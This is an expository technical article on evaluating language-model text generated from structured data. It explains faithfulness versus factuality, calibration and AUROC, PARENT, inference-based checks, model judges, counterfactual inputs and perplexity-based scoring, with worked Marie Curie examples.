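# Checking language model text that adds outside knowledge: knowledge bases and model confidence as tests of truth

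## Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Data-to-text generation turns structured data into prose, such as a match report, a description of a patient's chart or a paragraph about the results of an experiment. The data may be a table, a database record or a set of triples, which are statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object ("Marie Curie, year of birth, 1867"). Early systems filled in templates written by people. Today the usual tool is a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It also learns many facts about the world from that text. When it describes a table, it includes some of those facts, or things that merely sound like them.

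A model's source is the table, record or document it has to describe. Faithfulness is the text's agreement with that source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two terms this way because some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which gives both terms the same meaning. *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (Tay, 2025), an essay on search tools that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports that some benchmarks use "factuality" for both.

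Suppose a source contains two facts, that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. A model describes this source twice, and the two texts contain four different claims in total. Each is an atomic claim, a short statement of one piece of information that someone can check on its own. A faithfulness check compares the claim only with the source, while a factuality check compares it with the facts about the world.

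| Claim in the text | Relation to the source | Faithfulness check | Factuality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in 1867 | supported | pass | true |
| She won the physics prize in 1905 | contradicted | fail (the source has 1903) | false |
| She was born in Warsaw | added | fail (no birthplace in the source) | true |
| She was born in Kraków | added | fail (no birthplace in the source) | false |

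The wrong prize year is easy to correct because the right one is in the source. The claims about Warsaw and Kraków are harder to handle because the source supports neither. Both fail the faithfulness check, and an editor who deletes every unsupported claim removes a correct fact along with an error.

An added claim is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Researchers call it an "extrinsic hallucination" and call a contradiction an "intrinsic" one, a distinction that goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a basketball table that lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. A report that gives the team's record as 18-4 contradicts the table, while one that credits Houston with two straight wins adds to it, because the table doesn't show the order of the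 games. The standard definition of a hallucination is text that is unfaithful to its source, so "born in Warsaw" counts as one even if it is true, though the word is unfortunate for true additions.

Faithfulness and factuality also differ when the source is wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared true triples about Czech and Slovak matters with false versions, made by randomly swapping names, places and dates for others of the same kind. One false triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 instead, which is correct but unfaithful, since the instructions were to preserve every value. Such corrections had little effect on the averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the large models in the test scored 4.94 for faithfulness on true triples and 4.92 on false ones. These scores came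 from another language model, Kimi K3, whose ratings the researchers had compared with human ones. The overall penalty for false triples was 0.05 points with Kimi K3 as the judge and 0.18, still a small difference, with a second model that agreed less well with people. A large model copies a wrong date about as reliably as a right one, so a high faithfulness score is evidence that the text is true only if someone has already confirmed that the source is accurate.

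Some test suites now measure the two properties separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one test for whether an answer stays within a supplied document and another for whether the facts a model produces from memory are accurate. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 evaluations, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people looked for hallucinations in generated text. Agreement with the source was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers compared the text with outside knowledge, and in 11 the standard of comparison was unclear. In data-to-text generation, comparing the text with the input is standard practice.

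### When an addition is wanted

That practice makes sense where nobody wants additions, but in many tasks people do want them. Medical journals, for example, publish plain-language summaries of research for readers without medical training, and a good summary explains things that readers of the scientific abstract are expected to know. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), experts compared each sentence in 200 such summaries, all written by people, with the abstract. Of 2,740 sentences, 44 percent were explanations that added content such as background or definitions, and 66 percent of those explanations had no support in the abstract, which is roughly three in ten of all the sentences. That share is somewhat uncertain because the experts agreed only moderately on which sentences counted as explanations (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A strict faithfulness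 check would flag all of these unsupported explanations, even though the writers included them on purpose.

People may also want a language model to add reasons. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had a language model explain the predictions of a smaller statistical model. They told it to suggest why each factor might have mattered, for instance that people dislike aggressive play in football.

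In a medical record, adding outside knowledge is a fault even when the addition is true. For *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize 31 telephone calls in which doctors arranged transfers for patients with suspected heart attacks. Junior doctors then listened to the recordings and rated the summaries. In one call, the speakers mentioned a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis. The summary included a diagnosis that neither speaker had named, hepatic encephalopathy (a brain disturbance caused by liver disease). The raters found such inferences medically reasonable but marked them down because the study defined a hallucination as anything a listener could not verify in the call. Freedom from hallucination averaged 4.4 out of 5, tied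 with thoroughness for the lowest of eight ratings, though the raters agreed with one another only slightly.

Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrications and valid inferences separately. That seems right, since the dangers differ, but a valid inference can still mislead. The doctor who receives the patient reads the summary as an account of what two colleagues said. If it includes a diagnosis that neither of them made, it misleads the doctor about the call, even if the liver diagnosis is correct. Ji and colleagues likewise put the tolerance for additions very low in descriptions of patient tables. Scholars have a milder version of the same worry. In an example from Tay, a search tool retrieves a passage on the age and height of the Eiffel Tower and answers that the tower is in Paris. The answer is correct, but academic users want statements that they can trace to a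 citation, and the passage does not mention where the tower is.

So whether an addition is welcome depends on the task. Adding "born in Warsaw" improves a short biography of Curie, but it would be an error in a transcription of a register entry that doesn't mention her birthplace. The addition to the biography must also be true, which the source can't establish. There are two other ways to check it. In a reference-based check, a program gathers outside evidence, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as triples), and a model called the verifier decides whether that evidence supports the claim. A reference-free check uses no outside evidence and treats the model's own confidence as a proxy for truth.

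### What makes a confidence score useful

Confidence is a model's numerical estimate of how likely its statement is to be correct. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe several ways to obtain it. A user can ask the model for a percentage, read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. However the user obtains the number, it can be good or bad in two largely unrelated ways.

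Calibration is the match between confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a model attaches 75 percent to a large batch of claims, and 75 percent of them turn out to be true, it is calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. In the notation of Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, with n claims in all and bins B₁ to B_M:

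ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of claims in a bin, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are true, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes ten claims. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, and four of those are true. It assigns 0.6 to the other five, and two of those are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the claims, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

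Discrimination is how well the score ranks true claims above false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For the four claims about Curie, suppose the model assigns 0.95 to the birth year 1867 and 0.60 to Warsaw, which are true, and 0.70 to the prize year 1905 and 0.20 to Kraków, which are false. There are four ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The birth year scores higher than both false claims, and Warsaw scores higher than Kraków but lower than the wrong prize year. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has 0.5 on average.

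Suppose a model makes ten claims, six of them true, and assigns each a confidence of 0.6. All ten fall in one bin, where average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.6, so the calibration error is zero. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because every true claim ties with every false one and a tie counts as half a success. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated even though its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

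The opposite failure is also possible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who reports 100 percent confidence in every correct answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. This ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but 99 percent is far too high for answers that are always wrong. The table compares the three cases, each with ten claims of which six are true. It also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better.

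| Confidence attached to the ten claims | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four true), 0.6 on five (two true) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 on the six true claims, 0.99 on the four false ones | 0.40 | 1 | 0.39 |

The Brier score depends on both properties, which is why the constant 0.6 scores slightly worse than the model with imperfect but informative numbers. This also makes the score hard to interpret alone, because a poor score may come from a bad ranking or from inflated numbers, which need different remedies.

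Which property matters more depends on how the score will be used. An editor removing false additions from a biography needs discrimination. With the scores of 100 and 99 percent, a threshold between the two would remove every error and keep every fact, but no threshold helps if every claim scores 0.6. A reader deciding whether to rely on a claim marked "90 percent sure" needs calibration as well. Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. An engineer can take a sample of claims that people have marked true or false and replace each raw score with the share of claims at that score that were true, which would turn the 99 percent in the example into 0. This adjustment cannot separate true claims from false ones when they all have the same score.

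Comparisons of AUROC between models need some care. Servajean and Servajean point out that AUROC depends on both how well a model performs the underlying task and how well its confidence tracks its errors. A model that is better at telling true from false has more information to base its confidence on, so it can reach a higher AUROC without making better use of that information.

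## How checks against a supplied source work, and what they cannot decide

Most automatic checks of data-to-text output compare the text with the table or triples it describes. Some count shared words, some test whether one text follows from the other, and the newest ask a language model questions about the text. The four claims about Marie Curie show what each method can detect. Their source gives the years of her birth and her physics prize, but not her birthplace.

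### Counting shared words

Researchers have long scored text generated from a table by its overlap with a reference text, which is a person's description of the same table. The usual scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases the two texts share. They work badly when the person added things that aren't in the table, as people often do. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) found extra information in 62 percent of the reference texts in WikiBio, a collection of biographical tables and matching descriptions. One reference text describes the drummer Michael Dahlquist and names his band, Silkworm, which the table leaves out. An invented text that puts him in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, higher than the 0.73 for a text that correctly says he came from Seattle, as the table shows.

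Their own score, PARENT, compares the text with the table as well as the reference. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n-gram g in the generated text, the program first estimates how far the table supports it. The simplest estimate is

w(g) = (number of words in g that occur in the table) / n

The precision for n-grams of length n is then

precision(n) = Σ #(g) × [P(g) + (1 − P(g)) × w(g)] / Σ #(g)

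Here #(g) is the number of times g occurs in the generated text, and P(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. An n-gram that matches the reference counts in full, and one that doesn't match counts in proportion to how many of its words appear in the table. The program takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4.

PARENT also has a recall part, which rises as the text covers more of the reference and the table:

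recall = recall(reference)^(1−λ) × recall(table)^λ

The recall for the reference weights each n-gram by w(g), so leaving out an addition such as "Silkworm" lowers it only slightly. The recall for the table is the average share of each entry that appears in the text in the right order. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two recalls. The final score is the F-score, which combines precision and recall. In the Dahlquist example, PARENT scores the Seattle text (0.84) higher than the Grateful Dead text (0.76).

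Suppose the reference for the Curie table reads "Marie Curie was born in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." Three of the five words in "She was born in Warsaw" appear in the reference ("was", "born" and "in"), so the sentence's single-word precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The score would be the same if the sentence said Kraków. "She won the physics prize in 1905" scores 5/7, or 0.71, because only "She" and the wrong year are missing from the reference. The false claim about the prize, which contradicts the table, therefore scores higher than the true claim about Warsaw, which adds to it.

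If the reference mentions Warsaw, the Warsaw sentence rises to 0.8 while the Kraków sentence stays at 0.6. That is the right order, but the information came from the person who wrote the reference. Dhingra and colleagues count such matches as correct because they thought a system very unlikely to produce a word like "Silkworm" on its own. A language model trained on text about the band might well produce it and get credit, but it would get no credit for an equally true addition that the reference writer left out.

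### Testing whether one text follows from the other

A second approach uses a natural language inference model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to three labels: the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used one to check generated text for omissions and additions. They first turned each triple into a simple sentence with a template. To find omissions, they used the generated text as the premise and tested whether each fact followed from it. To find additions, they joined all the facts into one premise and tested whether the generated text followed from them. Each test passes only if entailment is the most probable label.

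Tests for additions and omissions are both necessary. A text that copies one fact from the source and leaves out the rest passes the test for additions, and only the test for omissions detects the problem.

In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text doesn't mention a pub, and the model gives that fact an entailment probability of only 0.04, so the program reports an omission. When the model then checks whether the facts entail the text, it gives entailment 0.11, neutral 0.17 and contradiction 0.72. Neutral would have been the better label, since nothing in the facts rules out children, but the program reports a hallucination for either label.

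The method agreed with a handwritten checking script in 91 percent of cases on restaurant descriptions like this one. It agreed with human ratings in over 75 percent of cases on WebNLG, a more varied collection of triples and texts. Dušek and Kasner looked at 100 disagreements from each dataset and sided with their own method in almost half of them, so its true accuracy is probably higher. Some of the remaining errors came from ordinary paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price range under £20, so even a strict comparison with the source needs some common knowledge.

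For the Curie source, a good inference model should label the 1905 claim a contradiction and both birthplaces neutral. An editor can use these labels to tell a contradiction from an addition, unless the program reports only pass or fail.

### Asking a language model

Researchers now often use a large language model as the judge. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) still report PARENT scores, but they also use model judges and split each judgment into yes/no questions. The judge receives the triples and the text, answers each question and gives a short explanation. The faithfulness score is the share of questions that the text satisfies. The researchers compared two such judges with human labels on 220 texts. The judges matched people well on omitted triples and detected contradictions and altered names, but they did not detect unsupported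 elaboration.

This gap is serious because newer systems typically err by elaborating. Human annotators found faithfulness problems in a similar share of texts from a smaller model fine-tuned for the task and from a prompted large language model. The fine-tuned model's errors were mostly corrupted or omitted facts, while the prompted model's were mostly additions.

Whether a judge should object to an addition depends on its instructions. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), which is for triples that a model has extracted from a document, lists as hallucinations any facts that are true only through outside knowledge. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) is more permissive and lets a model use its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires an answer based on the context. If a model adds Warsaw or Kraków to a short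 biography, a judge that follows the strict prompt fails either addition, and one that follows the permissive prompt passes either.

Human raters often work under the strict rule. Dhingra and colleagues, for example, told theirs to count any additional information against a sentence, even if it was true or valuable. A check that agrees closely with such ratings is a good check of faithfulness, but the agreement is no evidence that it detects falsehood. Some researchers don't separate unsupported text from false text. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, call a phrase about a "moderate price range" incorrect information because the source does not contain it, but this shows only that the phrase is unsupported.

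### Why true and false additions tie

The table shows the results for the four claims, assuming that the inference model makes no mistakes and the judges follow their prompts exactly.

| Claim | PARENT precision, single words | Inference label | Strict judge | Permissive judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1867 (supported, true) | 0.80 | entailment | pass | pass |
| Physics prize in 1905 (contradicted, false) | 0.71 | contradiction | fail | fail |
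| Born in Warsaw (added, true) | 0.60 | neutral | fail | pass |
| Born in Kraków (added, false) | 0.60 | neutral | fail | pass |

The last two rows are identical, and there is a general reason for it. A claim can stand in three relations to a source: the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither. If a verdict depends only on that relation, every claim in the "neither" group gets the same verdict, and by definition every added claim is in that group. A true addition and a false one therefore always tie. A tie counts as half a success, so for added claims

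AUROC = P(true claim scores higher) + ½ × P(tie) = 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

A better inference model doesn't help decide whether additions are true, because sorting claims into the three groups more accurately only puts more of the additions under the same label. Explanations of a statistical model's predictions have the same limit. A program can check each factor's rank, sign and value against the input, but the input contains nothing to check the suggested reason against.

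Real scores vary more than this. PARENT's precision depends on the number of ordinary words a sentence shares with the reference, and an inference model outputs probabilities as well as labels. Two additions can therefore get different scores, and in some datasets the differences might correlate with truth, for example if false additions tended to come in longer sentences. But replacing "Warsaw" with "Kraków" makes a true sentence false without changing how many of its words match the reference.

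A test on mixed claims can hide the problem completely. For *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung labeled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries by BART, a language model of the time. Of these, 1,921 followed from the article. Another 441 were true additions. For example, one summary added the first name Jean-Claude and the title of European Commission President, where the article mentions only "Mr Juncker". Another 421 additions were false or nobody could confirm them online. The researchers set aside the other 55 items, which misrepresented the article.

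Suppose a perfect source check accepts every supported item and rejects every addition, and all the supported items are true. The check would judge truth correctly for 2,342 of 2,783 items (84 percent), with an AUROC of 0.91. On the 862 additions alone, it would be right 49 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5. The overall figures are higher only because they include the supported items, which didn't need a test of truth.

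### Knowledge inside the checker

In practice, an inference model or judge may well score Warsaw above Kraków. The source is the same in both cases, so the difference can only come from what the checking model learned from the large amounts of text it was trained on. Where this improves the ranking, the check has become a reference-free check without anyone having planned it, though the user still sees only a faithfulness score.

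Even a metric based on word counts can use outside knowledge. A second version of w(g) in PARENT estimates from a training set how often a word appears in a description when another word appears in the table. If descriptions of tables that mention Curie often mention Warsaw, a description that gives Warsaw as her birthplace will score higher.

There is only weak evidence that such knowledge makes source checks good at detecting falsehood. In experiments by Maynez and colleagues, an inference model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness but only 0.26 with judgments of factuality. Even the correlation with factuality doesn't show that the model could separate true additions from false ones, because supported statements are usually true and contradictions usually false, which is enough to produce some correlation.

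Cao and colleagues explicitly used a language model's knowledge to check summaries. They removed each name or date from the summary and computed the probability that a language model assigned to it as the missing text, first using only the rest of the summary and then using the article as well. A simple classifier combined the two probabilities with whether the item appeared in the article. It judged factuality correctly for 91 percent of items, compared with 81 percent for a check of word overlap. Most of the gain depended on the probability computed with the article. In a three-way test, however, the classifier recognized 85 percent of true additions but only 56 percent of false ones.

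A language model judge can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the supplied source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that graded answers against a supplied reference answer, then swapped that reference for a different one. The judges became less accurate when the new reference conflicted with their training. When it agreed with their training, accuracy barely fell, so they could evidently grade against the supplied reference. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o and warns that stronger models may still have it, although the evidence for this warning is indirect because it comes from tasks other than judging.

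A judge model may have little useful memory of obscure subjects. Kochelka and colleagues asked two judges to classify 540 sentences about Czech and Slovak matters as factual, counterfactual or fictional. Kimi K3 called 44 percent of the factual sentences counterfactual, and DeepSeek V4 Pro called 45 percent of the counterfactual ones factual. A judge with error rates like these can't be trusted to remove false additions on such subjects, however well it compares a text with its source.

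### Rejecting or accepting every addition

An editor who has only a source check can reject all additions or accept them all. If a share p of the additions is true, rejecting them all wrongly removes that share. Accepting them all lets through the false share, 1 − p. The better policy depends on what each mistake costs. Let a be the cost of losing a true addition and b the cost of publishing a false one. The average cost per addition is p × a for rejection and (1 − p) × b for acceptance, so acceptance is better when

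p > b / (a + b)

If a false statement does as much harm as the loss of a true one, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. In a medical record, where nobody wants additions, a is zero and the threshold is 1, so no value of p justifies accepting them.

The early evidence favored rejecting additions. Maynez and colleagues had people examine summaries that four neural systems wrote of 500 BBC articles, and found that over 90 percent of the additions were erroneous. With p below 0.1, rejecting 100 additions stops more than 90 errors and loses fewer than 10 true statements. In the BART summaries that Cao and colleagues labeled a year later, p was 441/862, or 0.51. If losing a true statement is as bad as letting an error through, rejecting all of those additions was about as bad as accepting them all.

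The two figures aren't directly comparable. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a summary with one correct addition and one wrong name counted as erroneous, and they counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, which raises p, but they also counted unconfirmed items as false, which lowers it. Current models have learned many more facts than the old models used in both studies, so p is probably higher today, at least for well-known subjects. At p = 0.9, rejecting all additions deletes nine true statements for every false one. Accepting them all means that one published addition in ten is false, and a reader who has found the other nine correct has little reason to suspect it.

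The value of p also depends on who is writing. At least 73 percent of the journalists' summaries in the BBC data contained additions. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were factual and did not check them. 23 percent of the journalists' summaries were fully faithful to the article, compared with 27 percent for the best of the four systems, so ranking writers by faithfulness alone would put that system above the journalists.

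Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, found a similar pattern in basketball reports. Human writers made 3.25 claims per report that annotators could not check at all or within a reasonable time, while three neural systems made about one. The systems' claims of this kind were almost always false. The human writers had seen games and knew the teams' histories, and the researchers regard some of the resulting insights as a large part of what makes a report worth reading.

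The value of p also depends on the kind of addition. Thomson and colleagues describe a table that lists a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without naming the city. A report that places the game in Memphis will nearly always be right, because the league plays few games abroad. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose record lists pneumonia and "antibiotics". A generated text changes "antibiotics" to amoxicillin, which the paper classifies as factual but unfaithful because doctors commonly prescribe that drug for pneumonia. That classification is too generous, because the sentence is about one patient, who may have received a different antibiotic, and general medical knowledge cannot show which. A source check gives Memphis and amoxicillin the same label, so an editor who wants to know p for either kind of addition has to verify a sample by other means.

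### When the source is false

A false source creates a conflict between the data and what the model learned in training. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organizers studied the effect of this conflict with three versions of each input, a design that Axelsson and Skantze had published in 2023. The factual version might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961. The counterfactual version replaces his name with another real one, so that Lady Gaga is born in 1961, and the fictional version uses an invented person, Wonyer Lator, born in 4397. A system that only restates its input should do equally well on all three.

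Human raters scored the English texts from 1 to 7 on whether they contained only information from the table. SaarLST, a system built around a language model, averaged 5.88 on factual data, 5.33 on counterfactual data and 5.76 on fictional data. RDFpyrealb, which uses only handwritten rules and has no knowledge of the world, averaged 5.27, 5.19 and 5.25. RDFpyrealb's steady scores suggest that false data changed what SaarLST's language model wrote, because raters who simply marked down false statements should have lowered both systems' scores equally. Four language models used as judges gave SaarLST 6.86 on factual data and 6.66 on counterfactual data, a drop of 0.20 compared with 0.55 from the human raters.

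Kochelka and colleagues used the same design in September 2026 with nine newer models, Czech and Slovak facts and four output languages. They found a small penalty for false triples, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The table gives the penalty under each judge and that judge's agreement with human ratings (a weighted kappa). The researchers had adjusted the judges' prompt on the first sample of 540 texts, so the second sample, of 108 new texts, is the fairer test.

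| Judge | Agreement, first sample | Agreement, new texts | Penalty for false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.177 |

With Kimi K3 as the judge, fictional triples lowered scores even less, by 0.030 points. The large models averaged 4.92 on inputs they had themselves called false, compared with 4.94 on those they had called true. This suggests that they didn't do well merely because they didn't know these local facts and noticed no conflict, although they classified only about half of the inputs correctly, where guessing would give a third. The small models' average fell more, from 3.88 to 3.44. The true and false groups contain different inputs, though, which may not be equally hard to describe.

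Even the penalty of 0.049 may come from the judge, Kimi K3, rather than from the models that wrote the texts. Kimi K3 scored true triples 0.35 points higher than the human raters did, and false ones 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty, so the judge's greater leniency toward true statements could account for the whole penalty. DeepSeek's scores had looked acceptable at first, with 81 percent within one point of the human rating. If the researchers had relied on DeepSeek alone, they would have reported a conflict between source and memory more than three times as large.

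## Scoring added assumptions by how probable their wording is

A table of match statistics cannot confirm an added claim such as "Aggressive play is not appreciated in football." Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score such claims without outside evidence, using the probability a language model assigns to their wording. The score worked on sentences the researchers had altered by hand, but it failed on claims models had written to explain false data.

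### From a table of contributions to a story

The stories in this study explain the predictions of small statistical models. One model predicts whether a football team will win the Man of the Match award, and two others predict credit risk and students' exam results. A method called SHAP divides each prediction among the features, which are input variables such as goals and fouls. For each feature, it compares the prediction with and without that feature across all combinations of the others, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The contributions φ add up to the prediction:

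prediction = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k

For one team, two goals (the average was 1.3) raised the predicted probability of an award by 0.134, and eight attempts on goal (the average was 12.3) lowered it by 0.051.

A language model turns these numbers into a story. Its prompt contains the four features with the largest contributions, along with their values and averages. The instructions are to write about ten sentences that show the order and direction of the contributions and briefly suggest why each feature might have mattered.

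A second model, GPT-4o, reads the story without the table and extracts four items for each feature:

- its rank in importance
- its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction)
- its value, if the story gives one
- the assumption behind the suggested reason, as a single sentence

In a story where many fouls lower the chance of the award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football", the assumption is the clause about aggressive play.

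A program compares the first three items with the table. For each kind of item,

agreement = number of extracted items that match the table / number of extracted items

A story that swaps the third and fourth features but gets everything else right has a rank agreement of 2/4 and a sign agreement of 4/4. Both are ordinary checks against the source, but the researchers used perplexity to check the assumption.

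### Computing perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a string of N tokens with probabilities p₀ to p_{N−1},

PPL = (p₀ × p₁ × … × p_{N−1})^(−1/N)

The exponent averages over the tokens, so a sentence doesn't score badly just because it is long. The table shows three strings of four tokens (three words and a full stop) with invented probabilities.

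| String | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise is healthy. | 0.01, 0.5, 0.04, 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Exercise is unhealthy. | 0.01, 0.5, 0.0005, 0.5 | 0.00000125 | 30 |
| Exertion is healthy. | 0.0001, 0.5, 0.04, 0.5 | 0.000001 | 32 |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that a real model, Llama 3 8B, gives "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The first two rows reproduce that ratio. In those rows, "unhealthy" is 80 times less probable than "healthy", but perplexity only triples because the other three tokens are the same. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the same change would raise perplexity by about 25 percent. The third row shows a further weakness, since a true claim with a rare word scores worse than a false one with a common word.

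The researchers scored each assumption as a separate sentence, outside its story. A misleading table may lead a model to produce text supporting a bad claim, and they hoped the claim would be scored as improbable on its own.

### Tests on altered stories and sentences

To test the extraction step, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features and had GPT-4o write 60 stories from the shuffled tables. Extraction found a wrong rank or sign in all 60. They then ran it on 60 stories that team members had written from correct tables, and it flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so extraction had wrongly flagged one of 53 correct stories. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged stories were correct because extraction had flagged every story in the first test, but that test was easy to pass, since shuffling usually puts several errors in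 a story and extraction had to find only one.

To test perplexity, they drew 50 assumptions at random from the stories, dropped three that only restated data, and rewrote the other 47 to sound unreasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for five. The largest rise was for an assumption linking many absences to inconsistent attendance, which is true almost by definition. The largest fall was for one about students' social lives and their grades, which could be argued either way.

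Perplexity therefore identified the more reasonable version in 89 percent of pairs. Each comparison was only between a sentence and its own altered copy, which had the same topic and most of the same words, so this result is not an AUROC of 0.89.

### Stories about inverted tables

The next experiment was closer to real use. The researchers reversed the order of the four features and flipped the sign of every contribution, so that a model might have to explain why scoring five goals made an award less likely. If perplexity detected unreasonable assumptions, these changes should have raised it. Four models wrote 60 stories each, and the researchers repeated the experiment four times. The table gives the lowest and highest results, with perplexity measured by Llama 3 8B.

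| Writer of the stories | Sign agreement, correct table | Sign agreement, inverted table | Perplexity, correct table | Change with inverted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98–99% | 29–31% | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 31% | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98–99% | 24–27% | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large | 98–100% | 15–18% | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |

For Llama and Mistral Large, perplexity fell in every run, so their reasons for false contributions looked more plausible than their reasons for real ones. For GPT-4o and Claude, perplexity rose in some runs and fell in others. On average, Claude's rose by 3 on the student data and fell by 15 on the credit data. A second scoring model, Mistral 7B, gave much the same results.

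The researchers measured sign agreement by comparing the stories with the original table, not the inverted one. A model that copied the inverted signs as reliably as it copies correct ones would therefore score about 4 percent at most. The actual scores were 15 to 31 percent, so many signs had returned to their original direction, and nothing in the stories showed the reader that they differed from the input.

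The researchers suggest that the models were correcting nonsense. But a sign has only two values, so a model that is merely confused by a strange table produces the same result as one that corrects it. The better evidence for correction is that, in the student data, the models most often restored the sign for past class failures, which are hard to present as an advantage. GPT-4o may also have misread some stories during extraction because it favored plausible readings. Kochelka and colleagues later found that large models copied false facts almost as reliably as true ones, but they didn't ask the models for reasons.

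Corrected signs explain only part of the perplexity result, because at least 69 percent of the signs stayed inverted. Another possible explanation is that some of the assumptions were reasonable. A model that has to explain why low possession helped a team could sensibly write that such teams often score on the counterattack. The experiment shows that perplexity doesn't reveal a false table, but because nobody labeled the assumptions true or false, it is weaker evidence about whether perplexity can detect a false assumption.

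### Why probable wording is a weak sign of truth

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues themselves warn that spelling and unusual phrasing affect perplexity. Perplexity also depends on how much similar text is in the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared statements with the public training data of the OLMo model family, and found that their perplexity correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occurred in that data. A popular misconception can therefore have a low perplexity.

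*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with grammar. It argues that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely anyone is to express its message. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical. The difference in probability between two sentences mostly reflects grammar when their messages are nearly the same, but a difference in message can outweigh grammar. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs supported this account. Probability was informative about grammar within closely matched pairs, but it separated unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly.

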